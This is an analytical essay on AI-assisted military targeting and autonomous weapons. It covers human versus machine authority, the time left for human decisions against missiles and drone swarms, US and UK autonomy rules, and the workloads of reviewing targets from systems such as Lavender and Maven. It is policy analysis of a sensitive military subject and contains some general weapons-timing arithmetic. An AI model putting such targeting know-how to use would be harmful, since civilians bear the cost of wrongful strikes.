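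A military's use of a model for a task is also poor evidence that the model does it well. Central Command had mostly exhausted its target list by July, according to sources cited by O'Connor, yet Iran was still striking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether hitting more of them leads to victory. A war's outcome has many causes, so Iran's continued strikes don't prove that the rankings were bad, but they do suggest that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of their value.

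A War on the Rocks article describes a dilemma that it argues no algorithm can resolve. Intelligence locates a commander responsible for many deaths in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is secretly in touch with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. He is about to leave for an unknown destination. The decision-maker has to weigh considerations that have no common scale and accept responsibility for the result.

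A language model could still list the considerations, and might include one that a tired officer had missed. The author accepts that AI may one day weigh them better than people do, but until then proposes using it as a "live red team" to challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This fits the evidence from other fields, where machines helped most when they checked a human's decision. The army should use a different model for this check from the one that proposed the target.

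### Centaurs and minotaurs

Scharre envisions centaurs, in which human judgment directs mechanical speed and precision. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* gives reasons to expect machines to direct humans instead. Sparrow and Henschke observe that AI has advanced faster at planning and analysis than robots have at moving through mud or handling objects. It is therefore often easier to replace the person who gives orders than the one who carries them out. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms already decide what to fetch and from where, and people fetch it.

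Artillery could follow the same pattern, with soldiers hauling and loading guns while a computer selects the targets. An infantry headset that marks possible threats may at first only provide advice. But if it combines data from many drones and is usually right, a soldier who ignores it may endanger the whole squad, so its advice would eventually have the force of an order. Sparrow and Henschke also expect competition to push armies in this direction, since a computer can allocate targets faster than an enemy's human staff.

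Sparrow and Henschke dispute one of Scharre's examples. The American C-RAM is a radar-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and a human authorizes each engagement to prevent it from hitting friendly aircraft. Scharre considers it a centaur that other systems should imitate. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the operator will almost never overrule the machine, which would make the system a minotaur even though a human authorizes each shot.

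Scharre had already made an argument that answers theirs. He argues that an army that reduces people to following orders loses their skill at moral dilemmas and the "robustness and flexibility of human intelligence" (quoted in Alexander, *Conscientious Centaurs*, 2025). He also accepts that people may increasingly supervise rather than authorize as battles speed up. His answer is convincing only if the people in the system use their flexibility.

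Neither a formal right to refuse nor a high rate of agreement settles who is in charge, but that can be tested. A C-RAM operator who sees 1,000 engagements and refuses two, both because a friendly helicopter was in the way, is doing what Scharre wants even though she looks passive. If the army puts ten such helicopters in a simulation and she approves all ten shots, Sparrow and Henschke are right about her.

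Sparrow and Henschke concede that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the team, because a squad that follows a machine's directions may belong to a battalion under a human commander. Minab partly fits this description. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalizing targets. Lower-level staff then depended on software to keep up with the pace set by the people above them.

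Wood proposes a different model, in which people treat an opaque system much as a handler treats a working dog. The handler doesn't need to understand how the dog detects explosives, but she trains with it, learns when it is unreliable and takes responsibility for using it. This is a sensible account of what a perception system's operator should know. It applies less well to contextual judgments, such as whether an attack would be proportionate, because handlers don't rely on dogs for those.

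### Ground combat, air and sea

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He writes that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions.

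Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. On a street in a war zone, however, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a person at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues that a soldier infers intent from context and social cues, while AI only compares inputs with statistical patterns and therefore cannot replace human judgment in close combat.

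Ramos's own case supports AI assistance better than it supports this stronger claim. He had experienced soldiers, several sources and the authority to wait, and he still made the wrong decision. Comparing inputs with patterns may also be enough to recognize some social cues, so experiments, not a principle about computation, have to settle whether machines can do this as well as soldiers. Ramos does establish that close combat would be a very hard place to test or supervise an autonomous weapon, because the relevant cues are subtle and the situation changes constantly.

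Sparrow and Henschke also think land warfare is harder for machines, but mainly because of the terrain and the physical work involved. They are more optimistic about machines choosing targets, since every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft in a particular area may be a lawful target. That reasoning holds for tanks in an empty desert but not for tanks in a town.

The presence of civilians therefore matters more than whether the battle is on land. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported it descending toward them. Investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", a term Arkin later used in his case for robots.

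An autonomous system that used the recorded altitude might not have fired, which makes the Vincennes one of the better historical cases for trusting the machine. But an AI assistant that prominently warned that the aircraft was climbing might also have saved the airliner, if the crew had looked at the warning in time. The Gulf, a busy waterway crossed by commercial flights, is also more cluttered than the environments Ramos has in mind. A navy can safely leave more of the targeting cycle to a machine far out at sea than in the Gulf, where it needs to know about flight schedules, ferries and fishing boats as well as what the radar shows.

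## When an attack leaves no time for a human decision

The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he learned that the approaching aircraft might be a threat. A crew attacked by an antiship missile may have only a few seconds. How much of the decision they must leave to a machine depends on how fast the missile is, how early they detect it and what they still need to find out.

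### The time budget

The time left for a human decision is

D/v − T − I

Here D is the distance at which the defender first detects the weapon, v is its speed, T is the time needed to confirm and track it, and I is the time the defenses need to stop it at a safe distance.

Because the Earth curves, a radar 20 meters above the sea can't see a missile flying 3 meters above the waves until it is about 25 kilometers away. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers that distance in about 83 seconds, and one flying at 900 meters per second covers it in about 28.

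Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to track the missile and has to hit it at least 4 kilometers away, and its interceptor takes 5 seconds to travel that far. The slower missile reaches that point after 70 seconds, which leaves the crew 55 seconds to decide. The faster one reaches it after about 23 seconds, which leaves about 8. If the crew also want time for a second shot in case the first misses, they probably have no time left to decide whether to fire at the faster missile.

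Attack drones are much slower. One that flies at 50 meters per second and comes into view at 10 kilometers takes 200 seconds to arrive. But if forty arrive together, a single operator has 5 seconds for each, and less after subtracting the time needed to track and intercept them.

How long people need depends on what they have to decide. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second. In driving experiments covered by a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, people needed just under 3 seconds on average to take back control from an automated car. In two of the visual-search experiments, people took about 3 seconds in one and 13.5 seconds in the other to decide that an image held no target. None of these tests involved air-defense crews, who know their displays far better but have more at stake. Checking a second source, such as by calling another ship, can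 easily take a minute.

With 55 seconds, an operator can look at the track, check for a reply to an electronic identification request, and perhaps ask someone one question. With 8 seconds, she can approve the machine's recommendation but has little time to find information the machine lacks. ARI proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, which happens to equal the time per drone in the example. An alert operator could react in that time but could hardly investigate the target.

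Better perception can give people more time to decide, mainly through sensors in better places. An aircraft with a radar 3,000 meters up could detect the same sea-skimming missile from about 230 kilometers away, and the slower missile would then need almost 13 minutes to reach the ship. Ukraine listens for attack drones with thousands of microphones spread across the country. If such a network detected the forty drones at 50 kilometers instead of 10, the operator would have 25 seconds for each. Software that classifies a radar track more quickly also saves time, but it can't extend the radar's view past the horizon.

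### How automatic defenses divide the decision

For decades, armed forces have dealt with attacks that leave little time to respond by making most of the decision beforehand. People set the conditions under which the machine may fire, and the machine checks whether an incoming object meets them.

| System | What people fix in advance | What the machine decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
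| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships | When to switch on automatic fire, and what speed and course make an object a threat | Which object to shoot at, when to fire and whether the object is destroyed | The crew, though rarely before the first burst |
| Patriot in automatic mode | The mode, the criteria for each type of threat and the area to defend | What an object is and when to launch | The crew, by ordering it to hold fire |
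| Iron Dome, Israel's defense against rockets | Which places to protect | Where a rocket will land, and whether it is worth an interceptor | The crew |
| Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone | Rules of engagement | Which incoming drone to destroy | A human supervisor |

Phalanx is a last resort, with an effective range of only about 1.5 kilometers. A missile at 300 meters per second covers that distance in 5 seconds, so a crew trying to approve each burst would usually be too late. Besides its automatic mode, Patriot has a semi-automatic mode in which the crew must approve each launch. Public accounts differ on whether a soldier approves each Iron Dome launch. The most useful thing the machine does is predict where each rocket will fall, so the battery can ignore rockets heading for empty fields.

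Less is known about Octopus. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes it as supervised autonomy that needs no approval for each intercept, but gives no figures for its accuracy. It argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval for every intercept could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting Octopus fire under preset rules. The time available makes this plausible. Suppose each approval takes 10 seconds, and tracking and interception take 60 of the 200 seconds. The operator can then approve 14 intercepts, and 26 of the forty drones get through however good her judgment is.

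She could also approve the whole group at once, after checking that nothing else is flying there. One decision about forty drones might take her a minute, and the interceptors could already be in the air while she makes it. That would preserve human authorization in many attacks by slow drones if the drones arrive as a recognizable group with no civilian aircraft among them, though neither condition is certain. Slower weapons leave more time for judgment but also require more of it, because they are easier to confuse with civilian aircraft. A small propeller plane flies at about the same speed as an attack drone, while no civilian aircraft flies just above the sea at 900 meters per second.

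Errors with Phalanx show why the choice of mode matters. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, but both airmen survived. Leaving the gun on standby can also be deadly. When an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The gun might not have saved them, because the ship's structure may have blocked its line of fire.

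A commander who chooses when to switch on automatic fire therefore makes one of the most important decisions for the safety of civilians and friendly crews. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery every day, and its software mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile. If the battery is always in automatic mode, it fires at a friendly aircraft about once every ten days. If the commander uses automatic mode for only one hour a day, during attacks, that happens about once every 240 days, or less often if friendly aircraft stay away during that hour. Limiting automatic mode this way reduces mistaken shots even though no human reviews each shot more carefully.

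### The American rules for time-critical defense

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that defines autonomous weapons, normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before development begins and before troops receive it. The directive waives this review for a weapon that defends a staffed base, or a crewed vehicle or ship, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning fast or massed ones. To qualify, the weapon must be supervised by an operator and may select only equipment, not people, as targets.

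The waiver covers only the senior review. The weapon still needs realistic testing, and it must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Limiting targets to equipment presumably still allows attacks on crewed aircraft, so that rule would not by itself have saved the airmen whom Patriot batteries killed in 2003.

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons of this kind to defend only manned bases and vehicles. The 2023 version added the defense of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels, without requiring that the attack be time-critical or massed. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The best justification for the waiver is that an army that lets a machine fire without approval to protect people,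 such as a ship's crew, is trading one risk to human life against another. The addition weakens the link to that justification because it extends the waiver to the defense of vehicles with no one aboard.

US policy does not require human approval for each attack, although officers have sometimes believed that it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the US military's defenses against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong". The mistake could do practical harm if the people who buy defenses against massed drones insist on an approval step that nobody has time for.

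These rules may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the directive's update, also tells the department to revisit it every year. A defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill also requires that operators be able to supervise such weapons and intervene or terminate an attack, and that the department record failures and near misses. An arrangement in which nobody can stop the weapon would be hard to reconcile with the first requirement. Commanders could also use the near-miss records to estimate how often automatic fire nearly hits the wrong aircraft, a figure that is only assumed in the examples above.

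### When delay kills the defenders

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", according to ZDNet's *UK bans fully autonomous weapons after Elon Musk letter*. His examples were cyber and electronic warfare. The idea also applies to incoming missiles, though his wording is less apt there because even 8 seconds is far longer than a person's reaction time. The crew have time to react, but not to learn something that would justify overruling the machine.

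When a missile is incoming, speed is a good reason to drop human approval of each shot. Sparrow's dilemma between speed and oversight is real here, because a gun that can't fire without approval may never fire. But speed doesn't justify removing the supervisor, because she doesn't slow the system if it fires unless she objects. With 8 seconds she may not be able to judge the missile, but she can still stop the system if she already knows that a friendly helicopter is about to cross its line of fire. She can also stop it after one mistaken shot to prevent another.

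The operator's most useful work comes before the attack. She can keep track of friendly and civilian flights, narrow the sector in which the machine may fire, and switch back to manual fire when the danger has passed. Software can warn her that an approaching track matches a scheduled airliner. If she has no time to read the warning, designers can let the software block the shot, or require a radar and a camera to agree before the weapon fires. This adds an independent check within a fraction of a second, but it also gives an attacker a new way to disable the defense, by imitating an airliner.

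There is a case for full autonomy in places that no supervisor can watch, such as an unmanned outpost with no reliable communications link, but the need to respond quickly isn't enough by itself to justify it.

### When delay loses a target

Forces on the offensive can also have little time to strike a target. A mobile rocket launcher may stop, fire and drive off within minutes. According to ARI, speed is valuable because the side that completes the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster can act before the other side can respond. This does not show that human approval makes the cycle too slow.

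Suppose the launcher will leave after five minutes, software needs 30 seconds to detect it, and a drone 6 kilometers away takes two minutes to reach it at 50 meters per second. The drone can set off at once while the operator examines the images. She can use those two minutes without delaying the strike, and if she needs longer, the drone can circle for up to two and a half minutes before the launcher leaves. If the nearest drone were 15 kilometers away, it would arrive after the launcher had gone, with or without human approval. An army that loses many targets this way would often gain more from keeping drones closer than from removing the operator.

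Some targets, such as a vehicle crossing a gap between buildings, appear for only a few seconds. If a human had to authorize each attack, most of these targets would escape. Under supervised autonomy, the drone could begin its attack immediately while the operator watched for a reason to abort. The time pressure therefore supports letting the machine start the attack. Any argument for having nobody able to stop it needs another premise, usually that the communications link will fail.

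The harm from delay also differs from the defensive case. If the operator takes too long over an incoming missile, her own crew may die, whereas taking too long over the utility truck beside the house loses the army a chance to hit it, and it may get another tomorrow. A launcher about to fire on a town is an intermediate case, because delay can kill civilians there. Launchers are also military by nature, while the truck's status depends on facts that no one can establish in a few seconds. A commander could reasonably allow supervised autonomy against launchers in an empty area and forbid it against trucks anywhere.

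The American waiver does not cover this kind of hunting, since it applies to intercepting attacks, not striking the attackers. According to Just Security, the directive means that the US military does not currently authorize offensive fully autonomous weapons. An article in War on the Rocks stresses that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Both can be true, because a weapon that the rules allow still has to pass the senior review.

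Commanders can also mistake an ordinary target for an urgent one. The team behind the Kabul strike had hours to check, but they believed a bombing was close. If an army lets machines attack without approval whenever time is short, somebody has to decide whether time is short, and a person who fears an attack is likely to conclude that it is.

### When the attacker sets the pace

Bridges and headquarters don't move, and neither does a school that an old database lists as a naval building. In a planned strike on such a target, the attacker can therefore decide how long to take before striking. In Minab, analysts had about ten years to notice the school, and hurry became a problem only because the people in charge chose to rush.

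The revised US targeting doctrine treats higher tempo as a benefit of AI and predicts that tempo will rise further. According to NDTV, it says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. Its prediction about autonomous systems may well be right for missile defense, but it isn't evidence about fixed targets, because faster missiles don't reduce the time available to check them.

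An attacker can have good reasons to strike many fixed targets at once, because radars and aircraft scatter when a war begins and a surprise attack may save the attacker's crews. But the staff can check most of these targets in the preceding weeks and again on the last day. If they can't finish in time, they can strike the targets they have checked and leave the others for later. The need for speed is a reason to use software that compares recent images with the database, which shortens the check without omitting it, but it is not a reason to let a weapon choose its own targets.

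### If the enemy removes the human

Many officials argue that an army can't keep requiring human approval if its enemies don't. Britain had an unusually open debate about this in 2026. In 2023 the defence minister James Cartlidge had told Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, as Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reported. But when a House of Lords committee urged caution, the government replied that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*.

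Britain's Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules in February 2026 on the grounds that they were outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. In May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told a drone conference in Riga that humans should normally supervise, but that Britain needs to be able to remove them in some circumstances. His reason, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, was that adversaries may not accept the same limits. An official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop", as quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which also reports that other NATO countries are having the same debate.

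The enemy being less careful supports the argument only if it leaves one's own side less time to decide. In missile defense, it mostly doesn't. A missile at 900 meters per second leaves 8 seconds whether a person or a computer launched it. Autonomy may help the enemy send more weapons at once, which does shorten the time for each, but the defender would also need automatic interception against a large attack by remotely controlled drones. In planned strikes, the enemy's rules don't affect how long it takes to check whether a building is a school.

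The argument is strongest when two sides hunt each other. If two drone teams find each other at the same moment, and one needs 20 seconds for human approval while the other needs none, the team that waits loses. But if the waiting team's sensors find the enemy 30 seconds before the enemy finds the team, it can take the 20 seconds and still shoot first. Better perception can therefore leave time for a human decision, as long as the enemy's perception is not equally good. If it is, a state may have to choose between supervised autonomy in those encounters and losing some of them.

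The evidence from Ukraine also supports a narrower conclusion than British officials draw. Semafor writes that drones there increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents human control. This is a reason to plan for lost links, but it provides little evidence about whether a human with a working link is too slow.

Carns asked for an ability, not a rule for using it. Patriot crews, for example, have long had an automatic mode that they can leave off. The danger is that an exception for desperate situations becomes routine once soldiers have such a mode and their commanders want speed. The Cipher Brief suggests that for each type of mission an army should record where the humans are, why, and what it gives up in exchange. Such a record would at least stop the army from quietly using an argument about missile defense to justify attacks on trucks. An army must still follow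 the legal rules on accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians when its enemy ignores them, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, whom TecnoAndroid quotes, warns that less human control would strain those rules.

### Deciding earlier or slowing down

The War on the Rocks article addresses the problem of speed by relying on human judgment before anyone deploys the weapon. It argues that talk of a "loop" implies continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and that the judgment of the person who authorizes force matters more. That is a fair description of a missile, which may be impossible to recall in flight. But the quality of an early decision depends on how much can change before the weapon strikes. A commander who switches on a Phalanx is making a decision for the area within about 1.5 kilometers of her own ship, usually for a short time. A drone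 that searches for trucks at 50 meters per second can be 180 kilometers away after an hour, among people she knew nothing about when she launched it.

Decisions made before an attack can be much more specific than a general permission to fire. A commander can limit the area, the duration, the number of shots and the type of target, and make the permission expire if she doesn't renew it. Each limit reduces the mistakes the machine can make, but also the number of targets it can hit.

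Defenders can sometimes give themselves more time to decide, too. A navy can keep its ships farther from a hostile coast, and an army can build shelters, so that a missed drone does less harm and holding fire when unsure is less dangerous. These measures cost money and restrict movement, but they don't require the enemy's consent.

Slowing both sides is much harder. In May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes while automated programs traded with each other, and regulators then introduced automatic pauses in trading. Armies have no regulator that could stop two autonomous systems from escalating a clash. An agreement could set some common limits, and Britain has joined the consensus at the United Nations on preparing an instrument about autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The instrument's legal form is still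 undecided. Britain is also investing more than $6.6 billion in autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), so it is evidently not relying on its rivals to slow down.

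## When there are more targets than people to review them

A swarm of attack drones gives defenders too little time to review each target because the drones all arrive at once. Targeting software can create a similar problem for an attacking army by finding targets faster than its staff can check them. But most of these targets pose no immediate threat, so the army can usually choose how long to spend on each.

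### Ukraine's Avengers

In September 2024, Ukraine's defense ministry announced that the Avengers platform was detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian military equipment a week, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024). In August 2026, according to Janes, the ministry said that a system trained on the platform processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all targets in real time. These are the ministry's own figures. The 70 percent figure doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms, which matters more for civilians.

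If analysts spent ten minutes on each of the 12,000 detections, they would need 2,000 hours a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each. At 20 seconds each, they would need about 67 hours, which two people could cover. An army with hundreds of thousands of soldiers can assign 50 analysts to this work, but it may be tempted to assign only two.

Not every identification leads to a proposed strike, because the same tank may appear in several videos and many vehicles are out of range. The Cipher Brief notes that people still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. If Ukraine had the weapons to attack one detected vehicle in ten, it would have 1,200 proposed strikes to review, and five analysts could spend ten minutes on each.

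A weekly average understates the workload on the busiest days. Spread evenly, 12,000 detections a week come to about 71 an hour, enough to keep 12 analysts busy at ten minutes per detection. If an offensive doubles the number for a day, the same 12 must either leave half the detections unreviewed or cut the time for each to five minutes. Delayed reviews can also be less useful, because a tank may have moved by the time someone looks at the entry.

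### Israel's Lavender

The best-known allegations of hasty review concern Lavender, a system the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza. In April 2024, the publications +972 and Local Call reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and that its list of potential targets at one point included as many as 37,000 people. Meyer (2024) notes in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that the report named none of its intelligence sources and that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

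According to those sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. In the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one of them said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. That figure is one unnamed person's account of his own work, not a measured average.

The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack.

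The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them unnamed, who described a more varied process in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target center, and checking a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said the army reduced this to one when the war began, and a soldier said some units attacked without any confirmation. The IDF replied that an officer must approve every recommendation and that the tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

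If these numbers are right, a shortage of staff does not explain a 20-second check. A hundred analysts working 40 hours a week could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 people in about a week and a half. At five hours each, the longest check the Post's sources described, they would need about 46 weeks. The army could therefore have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each person, but it could not have investigated everyone on the list thoroughly within a few weeks.

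A 10 percent error rate would mean 3,700 wrongly listed people if it held across the whole list. It would still understate the harm to civilians, because it measures only whether Lavender picked the right person. The sources told +972 that the army accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often bombed the targets at home. A strike on a correctly identified man could therefore kill his whole family without counting as an error. The IDF says it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive civilian harm.

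In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. He thinks the IDF describes what the tools were for, while the unnamed sources describe how people used them in the rush after the 7 October attack. He relies partly on the IDF's announcement that it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, which would leave about 17 minutes for each target. He doubts that they could have been careful at that pace.

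In a comment on the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objects that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott trusts anonymous sources too readily. Cox says he took part in thousands of such reviews, and that several times his concerns prevented a mistake that would have killed civilians. These cases were rare, and Cox says recognizing them took specialized legal experience, so anyone reviewing at speed would probably miss them.

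### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 within 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first-day total ten times what was possible before Maven. It also cites an anonymous official who said language models make targeting another five times faster. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, says the 1,000 strikes were not necessarily due to AI.

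War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision, which assumes that one person made every decision on the first day, one after another. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, the first day's targets came from a long-standing list, and the pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS thinks new targets probably came more slowly once the list ran out, because people need time to identify and validate them. Most targets were therefore available for review for much longer than 86 seconds. However, a target can stay on a list for years without a proper check, as the outdated record of the school in Minab shows.

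Another common claim, that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, comes from military exercises, not from the war with Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The report draws on interviews with unnamed people, and it compares the teams' efficiency, not how often they chose the wrong target. No staffing figure for the war with Iran appears to be public. Army leaders also hope that units will one day make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people made those decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

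Maven could just as well give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. On that rough estimate, ten hours of work on a target included 18 minutes of analysis. If software collects the data, the army can spend all ten hours analyzing one target or give 33 targets 18 minutes each. At the average pace of the war with Iran, 200 reviewers (a tenth of the staff of the Iraq cell) working eight hours a day could have spent more than four and a half hours on each target.

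### Error rate and total harm

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and 10 percent are wrongful, so 10 are wrongful. Better software cuts the error rate to 4 percent, but the army now carries out 500 strikes, so 20 are wrongful. The error rate has fallen by a factor of 2.5, so the number of wrongful strikes falls only if the army carries out fewer than 250 strikes in total.

The additional strikes may also be worse than the first ones. Suppose the software ranks the 500 targets by confidence score, and 2 of the first 100 strikes are wrongful, compared with 18 of the other 400. The average is still 4 percent, but most of the wrongful strikes are ones the army would have avoided by stopping after the first 100. The later targets may also have less military value. Lavender's list reportedly consisted mostly of low-ranking people.

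Total harm may rise with either full autonomy or AI-assisted humans, which weakens the humanitarian argument for both. Human reviewers' limited time normally restricts the number of attacks, but a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift.

Arkin also misses this danger when he hopes that machines would kill less because they feel no anger or fear. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that some of the worst killing in history, including colonial wars and genocides, was calm and systematic. They worry that sorting people into categories and processing them quickly weakens the restraint of those who do it. These cases show that removing anger isn't enough to keep deaths low, though they don't prove that targeting software weakens restraint.

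The strongest reply is that precise strikes may replace something worse. If the army would have carried out 500 strikes anyway, with 10 percent of them wrongful, the better software cuts wrongful strikes from 50 to 20. The benefit could be larger if the alternative were to shell a whole town. Suppose shelling would kill 200 civilians, while 500 precise strikes would kill 120, half of them in wrongful strikes and half near lawful targets. Using the software would then save 80 civilians, despite the 20 wrongful strikes. Faster targeting might also save lives by shortening the war, as Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post.

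This reply depends on what the army would otherwise have done, and on whether it uses precise weapons. Meyer writes that, according to +972's sources, the army routinely used unguided bombs on Lavender's targets because the men were not important enough for expensive ones. Knowing where a man is does little to protect his neighbors if the bomb destroys the building. There is also little sign yet that faster targeting shortens wars. The war in Gaza had lasted 14 months when the Post published its investigation, and Iran was still attacking American forces months after the US had hit 13,000 targets. Either war might have lasted even longer without the software, but nobody can assume that more strikes now will reduce the number needed later.

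### Matching the review to the number of targets

An army with more targets than its reviewers can handle can hire more reviewers, check only a sample, limit the number of strikes, or focus review on targets near civilians. An invented example helps compare these options. Software proposes 1,000 strikes in a day, 50 of them wrongful. Two hundred of the proposals concern people or places near homes, and these include 40 of the wrongful strikes. The other 800 concern equipment in open country. A reviewer who looks at a proposal for one minute catches 20 percent of wrongful strikes, and one who investigates for an hour catches 60 percent. The example leaves out lawful strikes that reviewers stop by mistake.

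| Response | Reviewers needed | Strikes considered that day | Wrongful strikes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute for every proposal | 3 | 1,000 | 40 |
| More reviewers, with an hour for every proposal | 125 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Sampling, with an hour for 100 random proposals and a minute for the rest | 15 | 1,000 | 38 |
| A daily limit of 200 random proposals, with an hour for each | 25 | 200 | 4 |
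| An hour for the 200 proposals near civilians and a minute for the rest | 27 | 1,000 | 24 |

Hiring more reviewers prevents many wrongful strikes, but it is expensive, and the reviewers also need evidence to check. If the hour-long review of each proposal includes 15 minutes of new drone observation, 1,000 proposals a day require 250 hours of drone flight a day.

Sampling is mainly useful for measuring how often the software is wrong, so that a commander can stop using it if the rate is too high. It prevents few wrongful strikes directly. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 5 wrongful proposals in it, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. The commander also needs the result before the army attacks the unsampled targets.

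A daily limit looks best in the table partly because the army attacks so few targets. If it attacks the other 800 at the same pace over the next four days, it will have carried out 20 wrongful strikes, the same number as with 125 reviewers. The limit saves more civilians only if the army never attacks some of the targets, or learns more about them before attacking. If it ranks the targets, it can drop the least certain and least valuable. A limit makes most sense for planned strikes on buildings, and much less for strikes on rocket launchers that are about to fire.

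Giving targets near civilians a longer review prevents 26 wrongful strikes and requires 27 reviewers, while spending an hour on every proposal prevents 30 and requires 125. The Cipher Brief similarly recommends reserving human authorization for slower decisions where more is at stake. But it is hard to decide which targets need the longer review. If the army relies on its target database, a school that the database lists as a naval building may get only a minute. Reviewers should sort targets using recent images and maps, and give every building and person the longer review unless there is clear evidence that no civilians are near. They should also check a sample of the targets that got the quick review to find out what the sorting misses.

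### When approval is only nominal

An approval is nominal if the person giving it has no realistic chance of reaching a different decision. The length of the review is a useful clue, but the time needed depends on the target. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in an open field at the front is a tank, but it isn't enough to find out whether a man belongs to an armed group.

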